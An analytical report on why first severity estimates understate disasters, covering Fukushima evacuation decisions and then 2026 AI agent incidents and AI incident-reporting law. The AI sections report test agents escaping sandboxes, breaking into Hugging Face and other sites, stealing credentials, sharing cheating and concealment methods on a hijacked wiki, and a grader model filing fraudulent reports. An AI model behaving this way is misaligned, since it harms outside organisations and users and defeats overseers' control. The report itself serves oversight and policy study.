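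The model run stopped at 50 miles, where the dose was still eight times the guideline, so on the agency's own assumptions people somewhat farther away would also have exceeded it. Under the INES conversion, the iodine and caesium in the assumed release come to about 4.4 million TBq, nearly six times Japan's June estimate for the whole accident and about 85 percent of Chernobyl's release. A second calculation, with damage to several reactors and a fuel pool, gave much lower doses despite a larger total release, mainly because it assumed windier weather and a later release.

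Experts later disagreed about the advice. Wilson (2011) called it inappropriate and said it might have caused unnecessary panic. A panel of the American Nuclear Society found it "puzzling" and judged Japan's smaller zones adequate, according to the Associated Press (2012). Dale Klein, a former NRC chairman who co-led the panel, said he still didn't know what assumptions the advice was based on, although the agency had set them out for Webb nine months earlier. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2012), an advocacy group often critical of the nuclear industry, accepted that the release was smaller than the NRC had assumed but thought the advice was "the proper call" given the information available.

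The NRC told Webb that events had confirmed its advice, because Japan had raised its release estimate and extended its protective measures well beyond 12 miles. This supports the advice only weakly, because the extra evacuations were mainly to the northwest, where the contamination was heaviest. They show that 12 miles was too small in that direction, but not that 50 miles was right in every direction.

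Whether the advice was reasonable depends on how likely a release of that size seemed on 16 March, and the agency gave Webb no probability. VINnews reported that an NRC official told an advisory panel the distance was based on potential conditions, not site data. If failing to evacuate people before such a release would have been 20 times as harmful as evacuating them needlessly, a 5 percent chance of the release was enough to justify the advice. With three reactors badly damaged and little reliable news from the plant, the staff could reasonably have thought the chance was higher than that.

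The case is much weaker for the whole population. Most Americans in the area could leave fairly easily, but a general evacuation would have included hospitals and nursing homes, so C would have been far higher for the same p. Bill Borchardt, the NRC's operations chief, said on 17 March that the agency would also use a 50-mile radius in the United States, according to Scientific American. That would have required calculating C separately.

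### Deaths from evacuation

All the nursing homes in the city of Minamisoma were 20 to 30 kilometres from the Fukushima plant, where the government had told people to stay indoors or leave voluntarily. They evacuated within about two weeks, partly from fear of radiation and partly because food, fuel and medicines were running short. *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues, 2013) found that the death rate at five of the homes was 2.7 times as high after the evacuation as before the disaster.

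The death rate did not rise at one of the five facilities, a rehabilitation home with its own medical service, suitable vehicles and government help. Three of the others sent residents 300 kilometres or more to places that were not ready for them, where they slept on mattresses on the floor and went three days without medical supplies. Better preparation might therefore have saved many lives, although the rehabilitation home's residents may also have been fitter to begin with.

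Murakami, Ono and colleagues (2015), in *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher*, compared the harm from moving with the harm from staying. They estimated that 191 residents of three homes lost a total of 11,000 days of life to rapid evacuation, or about 58 days each. The shock of the disaster itself may account for up to 880 of those days, judging by homes in a nearby city that did not evacuate. By leaving in March instead of June, residents and staff avoided radiation that would have shortened their lives by a total of 27 days.

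This comparison uses the doses that people would actually have received, which nobody could have known in March. But the researchers also considered a dose of 100 millisieverts for every resident and staff member, and estimated that they would have lost 5,800 days of life in total. By these figures, a rapid evacuation would have led to the loss of about twice as many days of life as it saved, even if officials had been certain of that dose. A much larger dose might have justified it. The estimate leaves out the danger of staying without supplies, and the researchers did not blame the homes for leaving.

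Matsumoto, Sawano and colleagues (2026) report in *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters* that 43 patients from three hospitals died immediately after evacuation and 17 more died within three months. They add that Japan still lacks detailed standards for when hospitals should evacuate or shelter in place, for example when staff and supplies run short.

Officials could have foreseen some of this harm, because research on US hurricanes had already suggested that evacuation roughly doubles the risk of death for nursing-home residents. Other harms from caution were harder to predict. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi) reports that after Japan shut down its nuclear plants, electricity prices rose, people used less heating, and more of them died in very cold weather.

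A single C for a whole town does not reflect these differences. Healthy families can leave when the probability of danger is still low, while a nursing home may do better to shelter until vehicles, staff and beds are ready.

### Japan's unpublished worst case

In March 2011 Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked Shunsuke Kondo, head of the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, for a worst-case study, which he delivered on 25 March. In the scenario, another hydrogen explosion at reactor 1 forced all workers to leave. Cooling then failed at three reactors, and the fuel pool at reactor 4 collapsed. People might have to leave areas up to 170 kilometres away, and the government might have to help those who wished to leave areas up to 250 kilometres away, including Tokyo, according to The Japan Times' *Tokyo exodus nuke report's worst scenario* (2012).

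Kondo assumed a steady wind, ignored the terrain, and did not consider the scenario very realistic. In The Japan Times' *Crisis never came close to scenario meriting Tokyo evacuation* (2012), Kondo called it "total fiction" meant for working out how to prevent an escalation. Even an improbable worst case can be helpful when used this way, because it shows engineers which failures they most need to prevent.

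The government showed the study to a small group of senior officials, then classed it as Kondo's personal document so that it could deny having it, according to The Japan Times' *Cabinet kept alarming nuke report secret* (2012). On 31 March, several foreign companies deciding whether to keep staff in Tokyo asked about the official worst case. A foreign ministry official repeatedly refused to answer and said the capital was open for business, according to Quintana's *Fukushima Crisis Concealed* (2012). The public learned the details only in January 2012.

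Goshi Hosono, a minister who had advised Kan during the crisis, said the government had wanted to avoid "excessive and unnecessary worry" and that residents would have had time to leave. Kondo estimated that the authorities would have had up to a week or two to widen the evacuation zone, according to the Daily Herald's *Japan official faults nuke design, defends secrecy*.

This is a good argument against evacuating Tokyo in March, since waiting would have done little harm, but a poor one for keeping the study secret. The government could have published it along with Kondo's doubts and the expected warning time. Secrecy cannot have prevented much worry, because the United States and Britain were already publicly advising their citizens to stay farther from the plant than Japan required. The study's disclosure made earlier reassurances look dishonest, as happened with the unpublished worst-case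 figures for the Gulf oil spill.

Publishing worst cases can also damage trust if they repeatedly fail to happen. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that US tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher rate of false alarms, presumably because residents had stopped responding. False alarms therefore cause some of the harm in later disasters, and officials who ignore this will set their threshold for publishing worst cases too low.

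### Making high ratings easier to lower

Officials can limit these drawbacks by publishing a confirmed minimum next to the planning figure, so that people can see both what has happened and what officials fear. On 25 March 2011, Japan could have announced that the Fukushima accident was at least level 5, that the government was preparing for an escalation that might affect places as far away as Tokyo, and that it expected at least several days' warning.

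A minimum and a worst case may be far apart, so a most likely figure between them would help. British agencies now give the government's scientific advisers estimates of both the most likely and the reasonable worst-case release, according to the Met Office's *10-years of radiological incident response developments since the Fukushima Daiichi accident*. This helps ministers, but it helps the public only if ministers publish both estimates.

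Officials can also set a date for reviewing each rating, so that keeping it requires a decision. Japan's tsunami forecasters review theirs within about 15 minutes. The WHO's committee on mpox, a viral disease, met in February and June 2025 and both times advised keeping the international emergency in place. The WHO ended it that September. By contrast, the WHO sets no deadline for reviewing events that don't yet qualify for reporting, and its instructions are to reassess them "when more information becomes available". In the Gulf, a weekly review would have required officials to explain why they were still using 5,000 barrels a day.

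Officials will be more willing to start with a high rating if they can lower it later without being punished. They can announce in advance what evidence would lead them to lower it, so that a reduction looks planned. Forecasters who replace "Huge" with "3 metres" after a quarter of an hour are following their procedure and have no error to admit. Inquiries can help by judging a high rating on what was known at the time, as the Union of Concerned Scientists did with the 50-mile advice.

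Starting from the reasonable worst case and revising downward later works well for ratings, alerts and crews on standby, which officials can cancel with little harm. It works much less well for evacuations, because lowering the rating a week later does not help a patient who died during the evacuation.

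## AI agent incidents of 2026 and their growing known extent

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task with little supervision. These agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Many had been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat.

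The break-in was over by 13 July, but its known extent kept growing for weeks, as did the list of other things OpenAI's agents had done without permission. Some of these changes corrected earlier underestimates. Others came from searching more records or from publishing what the company already knew.

### What OpenAI's staff knew, and when

The agents found flaws in the software meant to isolate them and shared what they learned on an improvised message board. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives enough dates to compare what the agents had done with what staff knew at the time.

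| Date | What agents had done | What OpenAI's staff knew | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet against the rules | One internal team saw some of this | The report mentions none |
| 27 June | Gained administrator rights on an internal server the day before | Responders traced an alert to agents using that server to exchange messages | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
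| 5 July | Overloaded the server | Responders found the administrator-level compromise | Took the server offline and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing | None |
| 19 July | Broke into OpenAI's own cloud systems | An alert led back to ExploitGym | Began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | No new break-in reported | Stolen credentials linked the agents to Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face |

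The advice of 27 June underclassified the incident, because the compromise that responders found on 5 July already existed. Agents had created unauthorised administrator accounts on the server on 26 June. Responders already knew that agents were misusing the server, and checking its list of users would probably have revealed the accounts, even if no one had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in.

The staff had some excuse, because ExploitGym asks models to hack and a scan of the internal network could have looked like part of the test. OpenAI says that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, "with the benefit of hindsight". But pausing a test does little harm compared with a break-in, so even a small chance of a serious compromise would have justified a pause.

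A pause might not have prevented what followed. Responders acted firmly on 5 July, but agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, within about a day of the tests resuming. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about it or understand its importance. Barry Turner's study of British disasters describes the same scattering of warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as an account of signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

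The later public alarm differed from the June advice in large part because the problem grew after June, when nobody had yet broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not notice the break-in for a week, which gave the agents more time. On 19 July, some of them used material left over from the earlier attack to regain administrator rights. That day agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

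### From the first disclosures to the August reports

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. The company did not know which AI model was responsible and was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about the break-in.

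When OpenAI (2026) acknowledged responsibility on 21 July, it called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident". The publicly stated severity was thus high from the start, unlike Fukushima's initial level 4 rating or the first estimates of the Gulf oil spill.

The known extent grew on 28 July, when OpenAI added that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. Agents had also entered a few accounts during other tests.

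Two longer reports followed on 26 August. OpenAI reported that agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the processes that handle its datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also taken credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud services and internal messaging. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote the other report with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack.

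Defense One (2026) reported that the attack was much more sophisticated than people had realised. Neither company's first statement gave a number of agents, so there is no revision factor to calculate. The attack had ended before either company commented publicly, so the fuller picture reflects better evidence rather than a continuing attack. Hugging Face's "several credentials" was an understatement, though the company had said its assessment was unfinished.

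Other parts of the first accounts held up or became less alarming. Hugging Face had said that its published software was clean, and OpenAI likewise reported that the agents' one attempt to submit a code change never reached a release. OpenAI had described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release", then clarified a week later that it was a research prototype never meant for the public. OpenAI also first said the agents were seeking the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, which changes their apparent motive but not the severity of the break-in.

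### The wiki and other websites

In early August, Reuters reported that OpenAI had discovered further escapes from its tests. One source called the escapes limited and said that, as far as anyone knew, no agent had left OpenAI's network (Insurance Journal, 2026).

This greatly understated what the agents had been doing. From May, agents had used DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, as a message board where they shared ways to cheat on tasks and hide what they were doing. Seetharaman and Satter reported on 4 September, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that researchers had found more than 15,000 edits. The agents did not have permission to take over someone else's site, but researchers believe they did have permission to use the web, so the source may have been right about escapes in the narrow sense.

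The wiki incident was mainly a case of late disclosure to the public. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story appeared. Four people also said that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged one. It said the wiki had nothing to do with the Hugging Face incident and would not have belonged in a report on it.

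That is a fair reason to leave the wiki out of one report, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI published nothing about it separately. The company said AI developers have no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. On 5 September it acknowledged that more transparency was needed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Eleven days later it published a voluntary standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six incident reports. Misalignment here means behaviour the developer did not authorise and would not have wanted.

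Outsiders found many of the other sites by searching the web. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes nearly 30 edits on a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites. Agents had also used other people's access keys to query an FBI site that publishes crime statistics, though they took no private records. Some of the activity found in this wider search fell before or after the period covered by the researchers' first report.

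OpenAI also disclosed 53 cases in which agents had uploaded ChatGPT users' images to image-hosting services, where anyone with the link could see them. According to Mediafax, the company said it had already separated the images from users' accounts and run them through a privacy filter, and had since removed most of them. In August, OpenAI had said that the Hugging Face activity had no impact on customer data. Both statements can be true if the images came from other runs, but readers could easily have taken the August statement as a general reassurance.

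OpenAI confirmed that one of its tools had visited US federal websites, and said it had collected only public information. Transluce, an independent AI research lab, reported a crude, unsuccessful attack on a Department of Education page by agents that appeared to be OpenAI's. It also found unusual activity on other federal and state sites but could not attribute all of it to the company.

### Revisions from October to December

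By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations and was searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*.

On 16 October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company's public list had grown to 19 incidents. The four additions all dated from June, but OpenAI had not known about three of them until August or September. OpenAI rated two of the four "critical". In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it. In the other, a model looking up public data gained access to internal systems and changed them.

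Most of the 19 incidents took place in May or June, so the list grew mainly because OpenAI searched old records. The latest incident was a new event on 6 October, when an AI model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings.

Underclassification requires an initial rating that was too low, so late discovery alone does not count. The hospital-data case is different because an automated grader had assessed the model's work. The grader marked some of the responses correct and did not consistently flag the behaviour as a problem. It apparently assessed the answers more reliably than how the model had obtained them.

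California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November and called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

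The published numbers look like a steep rise, but they count different things.

| Published in 2026 | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | 4 | Accounts on other services entered during the Hugging Face incident |
| 26 August | About 700 | Agents in the attack on Hugging Face |
| 4 September | Over 15,000 | Edits by agents on one wiki |
| 9 September | At least 12 | Further websites found by outside researchers |
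| September | 53 | Cases of uploaded user images |
| October | Over 100 | Organisations notified by OpenAI |
| 16 October | 19 | Incidents on OpenAI's public list |
| 16 November | At least 80 | "Cyber incidents" in California's lawsuit |

A single incident can affect several organisations, as the Hugging Face attack did, and one wiki can hold thousands of edits. The figures of 19 and 80 are the closest to sharing a unit, but the company and the attorney general may define an incident differently, so dividing one by the other would not give a revision factor.

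### Whether the later finds were less severe

OpenAI has said since 28 July that it has found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face incident. It repeated this after the wiki became public, in a statement to ITPro for *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, and again in October.

The published evidence mostly supports the claim. A 2026 letter from Senator Blumenthal's office puts the later finds at nearly 20,000 posts, less than a third of the number of messages and files that METR counted. ITPro compares the activity on ten of the other websites to spam. The June case in which a model changed internal systems may come closer, since OpenAI rated it critical.

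But the claim covers only what OpenAI has found so far, in a review it expected to take months. Outsiders also can't easily check the claim. Representative Casar's office complained that the company had not released the logs the office had requested, and California alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little beyond public material and redacted messages.

Even if the claim is right, it concerns only the worst case. A list of incidents can grow from one to 19 without the maximum severity changing, and still show that agents break rules much more often than anyone had thought. Someone deciding how closely to supervise agents needs to know both how severe the incidents can be and how often they happen.

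### The incident Anthropic's search missed

Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own test sessions and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. It later found a fourth. Anthropic said it had relied on an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of sessions with internet access, which staff came across in August while gathering transcripts for METR.

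In the fourth incident, from January, the model Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its test target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test setup prevented this. It then gained administrator access to an outside organisation's machine, collected more credentials and changed settings until it used up its computing allowance. Earlier reporting had dated the first three break-ins back to April, so this discovery moved the known start of the problem about three months earlier.

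The wider search raised the count by a third but did not change Anthropic's view of what had gone wrong. The company called the incidents serious and more severe than the behaviour it had previously reported, but said they were not a new kind of misalignment.

Such incidents are hard to find by sampling. At a rate of three in 141,000 sessions, a person who read 1,000 randomly chosen sessions would have about a 2 percent chance of seeing any of the three. Developers therefore have little choice but to search with software, and what they find depends on which sessions the software examines and what it can detect.

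### A high rating at Meta

The first severity rating of an AI incident can also be high. In March 2026 Meta rated an incident involving one of its AI agents at the second-highest level on its internal scale. The agent had posted advice on an internal forum without approval, and an employee who followed the advice exposed data to colleagues who were not cleared to see it.

This is the opposite of what OpenAI's on-call staff did in June, and it shows that companies do not always start with a low rating. But an internal level mainly determines how urgently engineers respond, so a high one does not necessarily mean the company thought the damage was severe. It is also only one case that happened to become public. Outsiders cannot tell how often these companies' first internal ratings are too high, because the companies do not publish alerts that turn out to be unimportant.

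### Why a first account is a lower bound

Investigators of an AI incident count what they can confirm from the records they have, so a first count usually resembles a count of confirmed deaths after a disaster. METR explains unusually clearly what the figures in its report could have missed.

METR traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them and estimated that its records covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main message board. Complete records would therefore raise the known activity there by about a ninth at most. Some agents also communicated elsewhere, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained actions that an agent had disguised. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough access to alter it. METR saw no sign that the agents had succeeded in deleting anything but could not rule it out.

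OpenAI's search for transcripts also limited the count of agents. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by looking for known signs of the intrusion. A count from that set could not have gone much above 285, and a search for known signs is also likely to miss behaviour that nobody has seen before. OpenAI did not supply the nearly 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the message board until METR's third visit. Some of those transcripts were already in the first set.

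Other organisations hold some of the evidence. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had exploited a real website during a test conducted by Irregular, an outside security firm, which was still auditing the incident. A developer that searches only its own logs could miss such a case.

METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which limited the scope of their work to 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's handling of the warnings. Senator Blumenthal's letter cites a New York Times report that OpenAI dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week. METR was more positive, since the company had invited it back twice and provided more data when asked. Both accounts can be right, but the figure of 1,200 covers one message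 board over less than a week.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR said it had noted any important removals in the report. METR acknowledged that it had considered whether its conduct might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

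Some of these errors may make the incident look more serious than it was. METR warned that its AI analysts may have described the agents' deceptions too charitably, but may also have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The figure of 1,200 agents is likely to go up if it changes, while the description of how well they worked together could be revised in either direction.

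## Severity criteria in AI incident rules

OpenAI said in September 2026 that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting behaviour like that of its agents on the German wiki, although some legal reporting duties existed. In July 2025, China and the European Union were the only jurisdictions that required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California passed its own law, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

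Most of the criteria in the EU and US laws are *confirmed-harm triggers*, which apply only once harm has occurred. A dangerous event with no known victim can therefore go unreported.

### What companies must report, and when

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. One covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and the other covers the most capable general-purpose models. Both depend on the term "serious incident". The European Commission's *Article 3*, an official copy of the Act's definitions, limits it to an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

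- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Article 73* sets the deadlines for reporting incidents involving high-risk systems. The European Union's *Article 55* requires only that incidents involving general-purpose models be reported "without undue delay". The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply, adds specific deadlines for these models.

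SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents". An analysis by the California State Assembly lists four kinds of these incidents. New York rewrote its law in 2026 to be similar.

| Rule | Reportable event | Deadline | Does it apply before harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | No |
| | Widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days | Yes, if harm is likely |
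| | Death | 10 days | No |
| | Breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | Yes, but the breach must have occurred |
| | Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | No |
| EU code of practice | Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | No |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days | Apparently yes |
| | Death | 10 days | No |
| | Breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | Yes, but the breach must have occurred |
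| | Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | No |
| SB 53 | Theft of or tampering with a model that results in death or injury | 15 days | No |
| | Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | 15 days | No |
| | Harm from a "catastrophic risk" | 15 days | No |
| | A model deceives its developer to escape controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days | Yes |
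| RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, including the same kind of deception | 72 hours | Yes, for deception |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

The harm must have happened, but its cause can still be uncertain. In the EU, a reasonable likelihood that the AI system caused the harm is enough to require a report. New York's law requires a report whenever a developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

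Both US laws also have a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This risk shortens the deadline only for events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, so it does not by itself make an event reportable before harm occurs.

All four sets of rules allow a preliminary report, but they differ on updates. Under Article 73, a company may file an incomplete report and must then complete it. Signatories of the code must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks, state what they don't yet know, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. In New York, a developer that learns more "may" amend its report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California's law is similar. In these two states, a first report that underestimates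 severity can therefore stand indefinitely.

### Harm scales and hazards

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* rates the severity of AI incidents from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). It distinguishes ten types of harm, including physical harm, property damage, financial loss and violations of human rights, and sets quantifiable criteria for the levels. Like INES, it rates what has happened, so a narrowly avoided disaster gets a low score.

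The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) calls an event an AI incident if it leads to harm and an AI hazard if it could plausibly lead to an incident. The US and EU reporting rules mostly cover incidents.

Suppose hackers copy a leading AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A month later, nobody has found any sign of misuse.

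| Rule or scale | Result for the stolen weights |
|---|---|
| AI Act's definition | Probably not a serious incident, unless the loss itself is serious harm to property |
| EU code of practice | Apparently reportable within 5 days |
| SB 53 | Not reportable unless someone dies or is injured |
| RAISE Act | Probably the same as SB 53 |
| MIT scale | At or near level 1, unless the developer's own loss counts |
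| OECD terms | Hazard |

The code names the "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" and doesn't require that anyone has used them. But its glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation, and under the Act an incident is serious only if it has a harmful result. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could argue that the five-day deadline applies only to thefts that have already done serious harm. That reading would make the separate category for cybersecurity breaches nearly pointless, so it is more convincing to read the deadline as applying whether or not the stolen weights have been used.

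California's legislators chose the narrower rule deliberately. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, late amendments added the condition about death or bodily injury. The developer in the example may never have to report the theft, because it cannot see what the thieves do with the model on their own computers.

The answer could change if the model had copied itself out by deceiving the people monitoring it. The deception clause would then apply, provided the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test meant to provoke it.

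### What OpenAI reported to the EU

OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily briefed the European Commission on their agents' break-ins before announcing them in July 2026, according to officials quoted in Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

OpenAI went further in the wiki case and filed an incident report. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) quotes the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirming on 7 September that it had received the report and was examining it. Regnier declined to say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay".

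OpenAI may not have been obliged to file the report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and messages on a dormant wiki are hard to call serious harm to property. Hennis is a consultant, not a regulator, but this is a fair reading of the definition. OpenAI had signed the code of practice, which recognises that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and this may have made filing easier.

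In another case, involving the software-sharing service RubyGems, OpenAI was in contact with the Commission but filed no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI reported one case that seems to fall below the threshold and did not formally report the other. Either decision may have been lawful, but the number of reports a regulator receives under such a rule depends heavily on how each company interprets it.

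It is also unclear how far the Act covers models that escape during testing. Euronews raised this doubt in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published in October, when the EU was investigating both companies. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased research prototype. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the attack was reportable but future incidents may not be. An attack by prototypes alone could be such a case, although signatories of the code promise to report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle".

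### A test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues designed their own set of criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, then applied it to ten cases. Their eight criteria form a sequence:

1. Was AI a cause, and how confident are assessors?
2. Do existing rules exclude the field, as they often do for military AI?
3. Did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, escalate at once.
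4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 in severity?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Is there permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

An incident can end in escalation, a lower-level alert or no action ("discard"). The stolen weights in the earlier example would go straight to escalation at the third step.

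| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate |
| An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Psychological harm among chatbot users | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
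| An alleged plot to use the poison ricin, with no confirmed AI role | Discard |
| Military use of AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate |
| Russian-linked websites planted false stories in AI training data | Escalate |

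From these cases and their reading of the laws, Gomez and colleagues identified four design patterns that lead to under-detection:

- Rules wait for confirmed harm even when the danger is visible earlier.
- Rules assess each incident separately and miss harm that accumulates.
- Some thresholds are hard to apply. A developer cannot easily measure a breach of fundamental-rights law, while California's catastrophic-risk threshold is measurable but very high.
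- Rules expect an event with a beginning and an end, so they miss continuing harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

The test is weaker evidence than its name suggests. Gomez and colleagues applied their own criteria to the ten incidents, not those of the AI Act or SB 53, so the results do not show how many incidents those laws would miss. They also chose the cases and judged the results themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. The two Russian cases share an entry in the AI Incident Database, so the ten are not all independent.

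Two of the escalations are also difficult to reconcile with the criteria. The Grok images and the psychological harm passed the severity step once Gomez and colleagues grouped the individual cases. Yet they also report that neither reached level 4 in any single category under the scale's quantified descriptions. Both scored level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to combine those scores. The escalations may have been sensible, but they depended more on judgment than on the stated threshold.

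They are right that most triggers in the statutes require harm, but wrong on some details. They cite section 1107 to say that the weights clause in SB 53 also covers property damage. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) places that section in the Labor Code, separate from the chapter on frontier developers. The definition in the Assembly's analysis mentions only death or bodily injury, so the reporting rule is even narrower than they say. However, the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion applies only to catastrophic risks. One injury from stolen weights or a loss of control is enough to trigger reporting.

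The AI Act's "widespread infringement" includes unlawful acts "likely to harm" people's collective interests in several EU countries. It is therefore an exception to the claim that SB 53's deception clause is the only current trigger that doesn't require confirmed harm. The exception is limited, because it applies to high-risk systems and requires a breach of EU law, and the Act doesn't make clear whether the infringement must also be a serious incident. The code's five-day category may be another exception.

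### Many small harms with one cause

At the peak, Grok users were making about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a single image might rate level 2 or 3, so a company that assessed each one separately would never reach level 4, however many there were.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to report major computer failures. The thresholds include more than 100,000 affected clients, a duration of more than 24 hours and costs above €100,000. Firms must also add together failures with the same root cause if at least two occur within six months.

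Suppose a software fault interrupts a bank's payments 30 times in six months and costs €5,000 each time:

each failure: €5,000, below €100,000

all failures: 30 × €5,000 = €150,000, above €100,000

Assessed separately, none of the failures reaches the cost threshold. Together they exceed it by half.

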